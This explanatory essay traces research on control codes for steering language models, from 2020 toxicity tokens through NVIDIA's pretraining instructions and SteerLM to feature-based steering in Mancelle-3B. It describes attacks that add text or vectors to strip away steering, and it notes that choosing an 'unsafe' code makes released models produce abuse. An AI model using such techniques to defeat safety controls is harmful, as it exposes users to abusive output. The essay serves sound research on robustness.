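The clearest reason researchers gave for using other methods was the weak result from 2020. Solaiman and Dennison cite it when they review earlier methods, and so do Xu and colleagues, who built the safer chatbots at Facebook. Neither team mentions that a difference in training documents put the token at a disadvantage. The citations are good evidence of what researchers believed, but the result itself is weak evidence against control codes in general.

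Solaiman and Dennison also argue that applications differ in what counts as good behaviour, and that training a large model from scratch for each one "is not scalable". They add that it would be hard to find enough text that consistently shows the desired behaviour. They were writing about pretraining (the first phase of training, on large amounts of general text), not codes in particular. One model with codes could serve several applications, but only if someone had labelled the right attributes before training began.

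Castillo and colleagues raised this objection to codes in 2026, writing that a developer who picks a small set of signals and later needs to steer something else has to start training again. This is evidence about the method, not about anyone's motives in 2021. Developers also had ways around the problem. Schiller and colleagues had added codes to the finished CTRL model, and Krause and colleagues offered their small guide model as an alternative that took less compute than fine-tuning a large model. A new attribute always needed labelled text and some training, but not always a new model.

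### Reasons one can only infer

None of these researchers says they avoided codes because of the work of labelling a whole training corpus or the mistakes a classifier would make. These problems also don't explain why they would choose filtering instead. DeepMind's team had already scored every document in its corpus, and could have turned those scores into codes with almost no extra work. Filtering is also affected by the classifier's mistakes. The strictest filter removed a harmless document with a score of 0.06 from the training data, while codes would have kept it under another label. The work of labelling matters more in comparison with OpenAI's methods, since 80 answers are far easier to check than 365 million documents.

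Control codes may have lost their appeal from 2022 because users could ask for what they wanted in ordinary words, and InstructGPT had shown how much better a model could become at following instructions. A user can ask for respectful text without a developer having planned for that request, and can describe things that have no label. This explains less about 2020, when GPT-3 could do many tasks from a prompt but was less reliable at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that it needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT and often didn't follow instructions in less common settings, such as languages other than English.

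Prompts could also be unreliable substitutes for control codes in reducing toxicity. *UniDetox* (2025) tested a plain-language safety prompt on three models with about 7 billion parameters. The prompt made OPT-6.7B slightly less toxic but failed to reduce toxicity in Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and it made the text much less varied. Prompts and control codes both work only as well as the model has learned to respond to them.

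A more serious concern is that a model trained with a toxicity code still learns the abusive text, along with a label for producing it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can fix the code in advance, but once it publishes the weights, as Salesforce did with CTRL, anyone can choose the other code. Removing the text from the training data avoids this risk, which is a reason to prefer filtering to codes. It is not a reason to prefer the 2022 form of human feedback, because InstructGPT also produced toxic text when asked. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

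Human feedback also covered far more than toxicity. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted a model to write, answer questions, brainstorm or chat, and labellers could rank a useful answer above an invented or insulting one. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, an improvement that a "non-toxic" code could not have produced.

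The toxicity tests show why a developer might care about this breadth. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model trained only on the contractors' example answers was the least toxic of those they compared, but that people liked its continuations least. They suspected that many were very short or badly formed. Codes for several attributes could have captured some of the same qualities, but someone would have had to define and label each attribute. Rankings let the contractors weigh everything at once. No one in these papers gives this as the reason for not using codes, but of the unstated reasons, it best explains why human feedback appealed to companies with products to sell.

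### The case for an untested method

Gehman and colleagues had added their tokens to a finished model, but a model may need to see codes throughout pretraining. Xu and colleagues tried a version of this for safety, training chatbots with 400 million parameters from scratch on Reddit conversations with their "safe" and "unsafe" tokens. They also trained models of the same size on data from which they had removed every example where a classifier flagged the reply or the conversation before it.

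The table shows how the models replied to 2,000 Reddit conversations.

| Model with 400 million parameters | Replies flagged by a safety classifier | Replies with a word on a list of unsafe words |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| Filtered training data | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| "Safe" code | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| "Unsafe" code | 74.4% | 22.8% |

Here the code did about as well as filtering. The last row shows that the model had learned the difference between the classes very clearly, and that anyone able to choose the code could make the model produce abusive text.

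The results don't prove that early training made the difference, because the labels were also more informative than Gehman and colleagues'. The classifier flagged 16.5% of the human replies in the Reddit test data. If the training labels had a similar split, their entropy was 0.45 nats per reply, more than four times the limit of about 0.1 nats for the toxicity token. Each label also covered less text, since a Reddit reply had at most 128 tokens and the toxicity token applied to a whole document. Learning the code could therefore reduce the chatbot's training loss per token by much more.

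Xu and colleagues also tried adding the code late, by fine-tuning their 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot to use it. The share of flagged replies fell from 10.0% to 8.0% on Reddit conversations and from 1.8% to 0.5% on more polite ones. They concluded that the code had not brought large improvements. This model was larger than their other one and parts of its training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing either.

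Their tests with human judges were less encouraging. The judges read replies to conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. A 400-million-parameter model with the style code "calm" gave acceptable replies 60.0% of the time, no better than the 62.2% of a comparable model without the code. With "hostile", the figure fell to 21.1%. Xu and colleagues did not test the "safe" code this way. They also trained a separate classifier on thousands of similar attempts to provoke a chatbot. Replacing the replies it flagged as unsafe with a change of subject raised the larger chatbot's share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 94.4%.

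Xu and colleagues called their results on control "inconclusive" and said the area was worth further study. They used only small models in these experiments to limit computation. They trained one large chatbot from scratch for safety, to test their method of replacing unsafe replies in the training data. With limited computation and a classifier that already worked well, they had little reason to train a second large model with control codes.

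The arguments about timing and retraining depend on each other. If codes work only when a model is trained with them from the start, Castillo and colleagues' objection is serious, because every new attribute requires another expensive training run. If developers can add codes later, retraining is a minor problem, but late training can't explain the weak result in 2020. The rarity of toxic documents and the broad meaning of the "non-toxic" label would be better explanations.

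### How to tell a defect from an untested option

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train several models of the same size on text from one corpus, with labels from one classifier. One model would train without labels, another on filtered text, a third on all the text with codes from the beginning, and a fourth with codes only near the end. The labels should apply to short passages and mark a class that isn't too rare, so that the models benefit from learning them. Researchers would then need to repeat the comparison with larger models, human judges, and prompts designed to provoke abuse.

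If the model with codes from the start remained clearly more abusive than the filtered one, even under its "safe" code and at larger sizes, that would mean a label can't adequately contain what a model learns from the unwanted text. If the two were equally safe and the model with codes was better at predicting or recognising abusive text, training with codes would have preserved something useful that filtering removes. If the fourth model did as well as the third, codes wouldn't have to be there from the start, and developers could add them to models they already had.

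The combination that Ouyang and colleagues proposed would need its own test, because later training on human feedback might teach the model to ignore a safety code whenever a user's instruction conflicts with it. In 2023, researchers began to test codes throughout pretraining on general text.

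## Where control codes came back, from 2023

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA ran much of the comparison missing from the debate over toxicity codes. They trained language models from scratch on ordinary text, on filtered text, and on text with toxicity codes from the first training step. The codes reduced toxicity far more than the token had in 2020.

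### Toxicity codes from the first training step

The team cut a corpus of 339 billion tokens, mostly web pages, into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each sample with Perspective API. They scored samples instead of whole documents because a model reads only one sample at a time, and a long document's score can be wrong for any one part of it.

They tried two kinds of code. One was a toxicity score, either "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5". The other was an instruction in plain English, such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:", picked at random from a short list. Samples that scored below 0.1 could receive the non-toxic code, and samples that scored 0.5 or more could receive the toxic one. In the version with instructions, 90% of these samples got their code, which put the non-toxic code on 31% of the corpus and the toxic code on just under 4%. The remaining samples had no code, so the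 model also learned to work without one, as the politeness system of 2016 had.

For the filtered version, the team replaced every sample that scored 0.5 or more with a cleaner one, so that all the models trained on the same amount of text. The models had 357 million, 1.3 billion or 8.3 billion parameters, and the longest training runs covered about 300 billion tokens. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, across all of Gehman and colleagues' prompts.

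| Training text | Code before the prompt | 1.3 billion parameters | 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 37% | 35% |
| Most toxic samples replaced | None | 31% | 28% |
| Scores added | None | 34% | Not trained |
| Scores added | "toxicity: 0.1" | 16% | Not trained |
| Instructions added | None | 34% | 30% |
| Instructions added | A non-toxic instruction | 14% | 11% |

The instructions reduced this rate by an average of 61% across the four smaller training runs and by almost 70% for the largest model. Nearly all of the reduction depended on putting the code in front of the prompt, since the same models without a code were only slightly less toxic than the ordinary ones.

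The codes did little harm to the model's other abilities. Its average accuracy on five tests of language understanding and common sense stayed within 1.5% of the ordinary model's, but the team ran these tests without a code. They used the non-toxic code in only one other task, a short writing exercise, where scores rose in most runs and fell slightly in others.

There is only weak evidence that a model trained on labelled abuse recognises it better than a filtered model does, as supporters of codes had hoped. On four tests of detecting offensive text, where guessing would score 50, the 8.3-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 with ordinary training, 61.7 with instructions and 61.0 with filtering. Most of the smaller models scored too close to 50 for a comparison to mean much.

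### Why it worked better than in 2020

The biggest difference was probably how much text counted as "non-toxic". In 2020, all but the most toxic 2% of documents seem to have counted, whereas NVIDIA applied its non-toxic code to only the cleanest 35% of samples. A model that had learned NVIDIA's code perfectly would therefore write cleaner text than average.

The code's narrower meaning also meant that learning it could reduce the model's loss more. On a sample that carries the code, it could lower an ideal model's loss by up to $-\ln 0.346$, or 1.06 nats. The non-toxic token of 2020 could lower it by at most 0.02 nats per document. NVIDIA's samples were longer than those documents, but the maximum reduction per token was still about eleven times as large.

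The model also trained on far more labeled examples. In the longer training runs, about 47 million samples carried the non-toxic instruction, compared with fewer than 150,000 documents in 2020. When Prabhumoye and colleagues put the instruction on only 3.8% of samples instead of 31%, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation rose from 14% to 25% for the 357-million-parameter model and from 14% to 18% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

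The wording of the code seems to matter less than Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest. They conclude that instructions work better than scores, but in their main experiment the instructions also appeared on nearly twice as many clean samples. When they used scores on an equal share of samples in one small training run, the two did about equally well, at 14% for scores and 15% for instructions.

Describing the desired text in plain English does not replace training a model to follow control codes. *RSA-Control* (2024) reports that putting a description such as "the text is non-toxic" before a prompt made the output of an ordinary GPT-2 more toxic, probably because people on the web often write such phrases just before something that others could find offensive.

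None of NVIDIA's models received the codes late in training, so the experiment can't show whether starting early made a difference. It also put filtering at a disadvantage, the reverse of what happened in 2020. The filter removed only the worst 4% of samples, while the non-toxic code steered the model toward text like the cleanest 35%. In a small training run, lowering the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 cut the rate from 29% to 23%, against 15% for the instructions. The team did not try stricter filters because they would have struggled to find enough clean text to replace what they removed. A filter as strict as the non-toxic code would discard about two thirds of the corpus. This is the best practical argument for codes in the paper, because the coded model could learn from all of that text and still imitate only the cleanest part.

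Prabhumoye and colleagues also compared their method with figures for DExperts from an earlier NVIDIA paper. DExperts reduced toxicity slightly more (69.5% versus 63.5%) but lowered accuracy on the standard tests by 15%, compared with 1.3% for the instructions. The accuracy comparison favors the instructions because the model they had trained was tested without its code.

The same detector labelled the training data and scored the output, with no human judges, so the model may partly have learned to produce text that the detector rates as non-toxic, including by picking up its bias against some dialects. The team also acknowledges that a user can get toxic text by putting the toxic code in front of a prompt.

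Google was using toxicity codes at about the same time, in its large 2023 model PaLM 2. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on open training data, the PaLM 2 technical report mentions control tokens as a way of dealing with toxicity but gives too few details about them. The report names Perspective API as the detector, but not the threshold or the length of text that Google scored.

Other work brought labels back into pretraining more generally. According to Castillo and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues (2023) labelled segments of text as good or bad and reduced unwanted output, even with prompts designed to provoke it. Maini and colleagues (2025) combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rephrased text and examples of refusals. Gao and colleagues (2025) found that web addresses made pretraining more efficient and let users reduce harmful output.

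### Codes for the quality of an answer

Developers also began to use codes after pretraining, as a direct alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *SteerLM*, another NVIDIA paper, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that this kind of training is complicated to run, usually reduces the quality of an answer to a single score, and builds in values that users can't change later. SteerLM instead labels each answer with several scores and lets users choose the scores they want.

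In this method, developers first train a model to predict how people would score an answer on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and toxicity, usually from 0 to 4. They then use this model to label large collections of existing answers. Finally, they fine-tune a language model on the labelled answers, with the scores written out as text. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes NVIDIA's training software, gives the example "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0". A user who adds this line to a prompt is asking for the kind of answer that received those scores in training. Developers can also have the fine-tuned model write new answers, which they label and use for another round of training.

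Scoring the answers lets the model learn from bad ones without treating them as examples to follow. But a code can only select among things the model has learned to write, so asking for a correctness of 4 will not supply a fact the model doesn't know.

NVIDIA reported a total score of 655.75 for a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model on Vicuna, an automatic chatbot test. Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model, scored 646.25, and a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with human feedback scored 612.75. The models differed in size and in what they had learned before fine-tuning, so the scores show that SteerLM could produce a competitive chatbot, but not that it generally works better than training with human feedback.

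*HelpSteer* (2023) describes how NVIDIA applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with nine attributes. The public could use the resulting chatbot and set its creativity, complexity and verbosity. It scored 7.54 on MT Bench, another automatic test. According to NVIDIA, this was the highest score in November 2023 among models trained on open datasets and available for commercial use.

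Nothing in the original method checks that an answer actually has the requested scores, as NVIDIA's researchers pointed out in *HelpSteer2* (2024). They proposed SteerLM 2.0 to correct this. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and requested scores $a$, Bayes' rule gives the distribution that the model ought to follow:

$$P(y\mid x,a)\propto P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

The model that predicts scores supplies the first factor, and a language model without codes supplies the second. The original SteerLM model generates several answers to each prompt, and the new model is trained to match the probabilities that the formula assigns to them. GeDi used the same rule to adjust every token during generation, but SteerLM 2.0 applies it during training, so the finished model can generate text without a guide.

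*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports less success with the original SteerLM method. Its version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and ended with a very high perplexity. That version differed from NVIDIA's in several ways, so the result may reflect those changes more than the method.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained *OpenChat* on a small amount of expert material and a much larger amount of weaker material. Ordinary fine-tuning would treat both alike, but OpenChat conditions the model on which of the two each answer came from, so it needs no scores for individual answers. This is close to CTRL's use of domain codes, except that the source now indicates quality. The method suits developers who know where their data came from but can't afford to have people rank it.

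Newer released models also use control codes. Step 3.5 Flash's training texts include source lines, and Qwen3 and SmolLM3 (a 3-billion-parameter model from 2025) use reasoning tags, but none of these codes is for safety.

### Codes in place of private details

A code can also list the names, dates and places that a text should contain. Zhao and Field (2025), in *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, used such codes to produce artificial court records and medical notes that researchers could share without exposing anyone. Removing the names from real records is risky because software tends to miss a few, and these stand out among the blacked-out ones. If a real name slips into an artificial record, readers can't tell it from the invented names around it.

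Zhao and Field listed the identifying details from each real document by type in a code, such as "PERSON: Alice Jones, John Smith". In one version of the method, they showed a language model three real documents with their codes, then a new code full of invented details, and the model wrote a document to match. The program could also block the model from using any identifier from the three examples. In the other version, they used pairs of codes and documents to train a short set of vectors that goes before the input. One part of the training loss rewards the model for giving the identifiers a higher probability than the original model would. Because the identifiers are already in the code, this probably teaches the model to copy names from there rather than memorize them. Given a code with invented names, it then copies those.

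The table shows results for cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Overlap measures how much of the wording matches the original documents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how well a model trained on the artificial text predicts real court records.

| Method | Texts with a real identifier | Overlap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples, no codes | 50.0% | 0.43 | 11.7 |
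| Three examples with codes | 3.3% | 0.31 | 11.8 |
| The same, with identifiers blocked | 0.0% | 0.36 | 12.0 |
| Trained vectors with codes | 3.9% | 0.13 | 10.5 |
| The same, with the extra loss terms | 2.6% | 0.10 | 10.2 |
| Training with added noise | 1.6% | 0.13 | 12.8 |

Codes reduced the share of texts with leaks from half to a few percent. The first column makes the trained versions look worse than they are, because any identifier from the whole training set counted as a leak for them, while only identifiers in the three examples counted for the others. Text written from examples also copied much more of the original wording, which could identify someone even without a name.

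The last row shows the standard approach, which adds random noise during training so that no single document can influence the model too much. It leaked less than the trained vectors but produced less useful text. It also has a mathematical guarantee, which codes lack. Blocking requires finding the identifiers first, and when Zhao and Field left this to software, real identifiers still appeared in 0.8% of the texts. A larger model with 8 billion parameters leaked in 3.6% of texts even with blocking. Zhao and Field suspect that it had already seen the court cases, which are public.

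### Hundreds of features in place of a few codes

All these methods require developers to choose the codes before training. Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving their model, Mancelle-3B, a vocabulary of 844 features that can describe almost any text. They also addressed the other old weakness of control codes, that a prompt can override them.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is a feature, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a style. Castillo and colleagues cut educational web pages into segments of about 256 tokens and ran them through Google's Gemma 3 model and an autoencoder with 65,536 features. Another language model picked out 16,261 features that were common enough and had a clear meaning. The team then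 merged similar features into groups and kept the 844 groups that together described the corpus best.

Each training segment came with some of the features it contained and some that it lacked, usually about a dozen of each. The absent features work like an anti-code. There are about $e^{61}$ ways to choose 12 features from 844, so the features a segment contains could in principle lower its loss by up to 61 nats, compared with 3.9 for one of 50 codes. The actual reduction is much smaller because many features occur together and the preceding text makes others easy to guess. Still, training pushes the model to use these features much more strongly than it pushed CTRL to use its domain codes.

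Splicing the training text strengthened this incentive. Castillo and colleagues cut the documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled what came next, so an article about volcanoes might continue as a recipe. The model could then predict the change only from the features, which would include cooking. At these cuts, the list of absent features also includes features of the original continuation, such as volcanoes.

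The separate channel for these signals is an encoder, whose output the network that writes the text can read but not change. During generation there is no next segment to take features from, so the model has to predict them from the text so far. It learns to do so through a second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}$$

To steer the model, a program mixes these predicted features with the features of the desired concept. It finds the concept's features from either 144 example texts, half of which express the concept, or a one-sentence description. Given a description, the program finds the features whose own descriptions are most similar, then applies a learned correction. The correction brought the result much closer to the features found from examples but raised the steering score only slightly, from 1.10 to 1.14 out of 2.

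### How well the features steered

Castillo and colleagues tested 100 concepts, such as electrical circuits and networks, each with 10 unrelated instructions. The model had to follow the instruction and work the concept into its reply. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for its use of the concept, its fluency and its response to the instruction.

They compared Mancelle-3B with three models of similar size. Pythia had a similar amount of pretraining, while Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 had over 20 times as much. They also fine-tuned two versions of Pythia on the 361,000 steered conversations used to train Mancelle-3B. One version received the concept as a written instruction, and the other received it as a list of features with scores, in the style of SteerLM.

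They then attacked the steering by adding text to the request, aiming to remove the concept but keep the reply readable. In one attack, a language model repeatedly revised this text, and in the other, the team trained a model to write it. The last column counts only concepts the system had expressed clearly before the attack.

| System | Concept | Fluency | Concept score kept after revised text | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
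|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, from examples | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, from a description | 1.14 | 0.93 | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, prompt | 0.45 | 1.22 | 76% | 0 of 6 |
| Pythia fine-tuned for steering, prompt | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia fine-tuned for steering, feature list | 1.13 | 1.06 | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5, prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% | 37 of 39 |
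| SmolLM3, prompt | 1.21 | 1.45 | 19% | 36 of 38 |

Without an attack, Mancelle-3B steered about as well as a prompt did on Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, but its replies were clearly less fluent. Under attack, it had the advantage because prompts on the two stronger models lost most of their effect. Those models' replies then became more fluent, since the models had gone back to answering normally.

Pythia had no codes in pretraining, but after fine-tuning it followed a written concept better than Mancelle-3B followed its features. The test somewhat favoured Pythia, because its instructions had the same format as in training. Even so, developers evidently don't need to pretrain with codes to get strong steering. Early training or the separate encoder seems to help more with resistance to attack. The fine-tuned Pythia still had the higher concept score after the revised text (1.41 compared with 1.23),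 but the lower score against the trained attacker (1.14 compared with 1.33).

The fine-tuned Pythia fell much further behind when the attacker could add vectors that don't correspond to any real words. Its score dropped to 0.56, while Mancelle-3B kept a score of 1.06 with features from examples and 0.97 with features from a description. An attacker who could directly change the internal states weakened Mancelle-3B's steering about as much as that of the other models. The separate encoder protects against hostile text but not against someone who controls the model.

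The text can also have some influence on the encoder, because the model predicts its own features from what it has read. An attacker might manipulate those predictions, though Castillo and colleagues expect that this would require access to the model's internals. The trained attacker's text could affect the predictions, but it still removed very few concepts.

In a smaller but closer comparison, the team trained a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model on the same documents. After the attacks, the small Mancelle's concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model's best was 0.83. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show which part is responsible, because the ordinary model had neither the features nor the encoder. Testing a model that received the same features as plain control codes at the start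 of each segment would show whether the encoder is necessary.

### What the extra control costs

Mancelle-3B is a weak model by current standards. It scored 35.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%. Pythia scored 38.6% and Qwen2.5 57.0%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to their small dataset of 54 billion tokens, which they repeated almost ten times during training.

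They kept the dataset small because labelling takes a lot of compute. Extracting the features took 5 to 10% of their compute, even though they could reuse the labels each time the model reread the text. If the model had read only new text, labelling would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. NVIDIA's toxicity codes needed only a classifier's score for each sample.

The scores are rough. When people rated 150 of the replies, their concept scores exactly matched the automatic judge's 60% of the time, slightly more often than they matched each other's. The judge scored fluency much lower than people did, giving only 1 out of 2 to 73 of the 88 replies that people gave full marks.

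The steering tests also used concepts such as database operations and proper nouns, so they provide little direct evidence about toxicity or other harmful behaviour. To use the features for safety, a developer would have to find out whether the 844 groups describe harmful text precisely enough, and whether steering away from it works as reliably as steering towards a topic.
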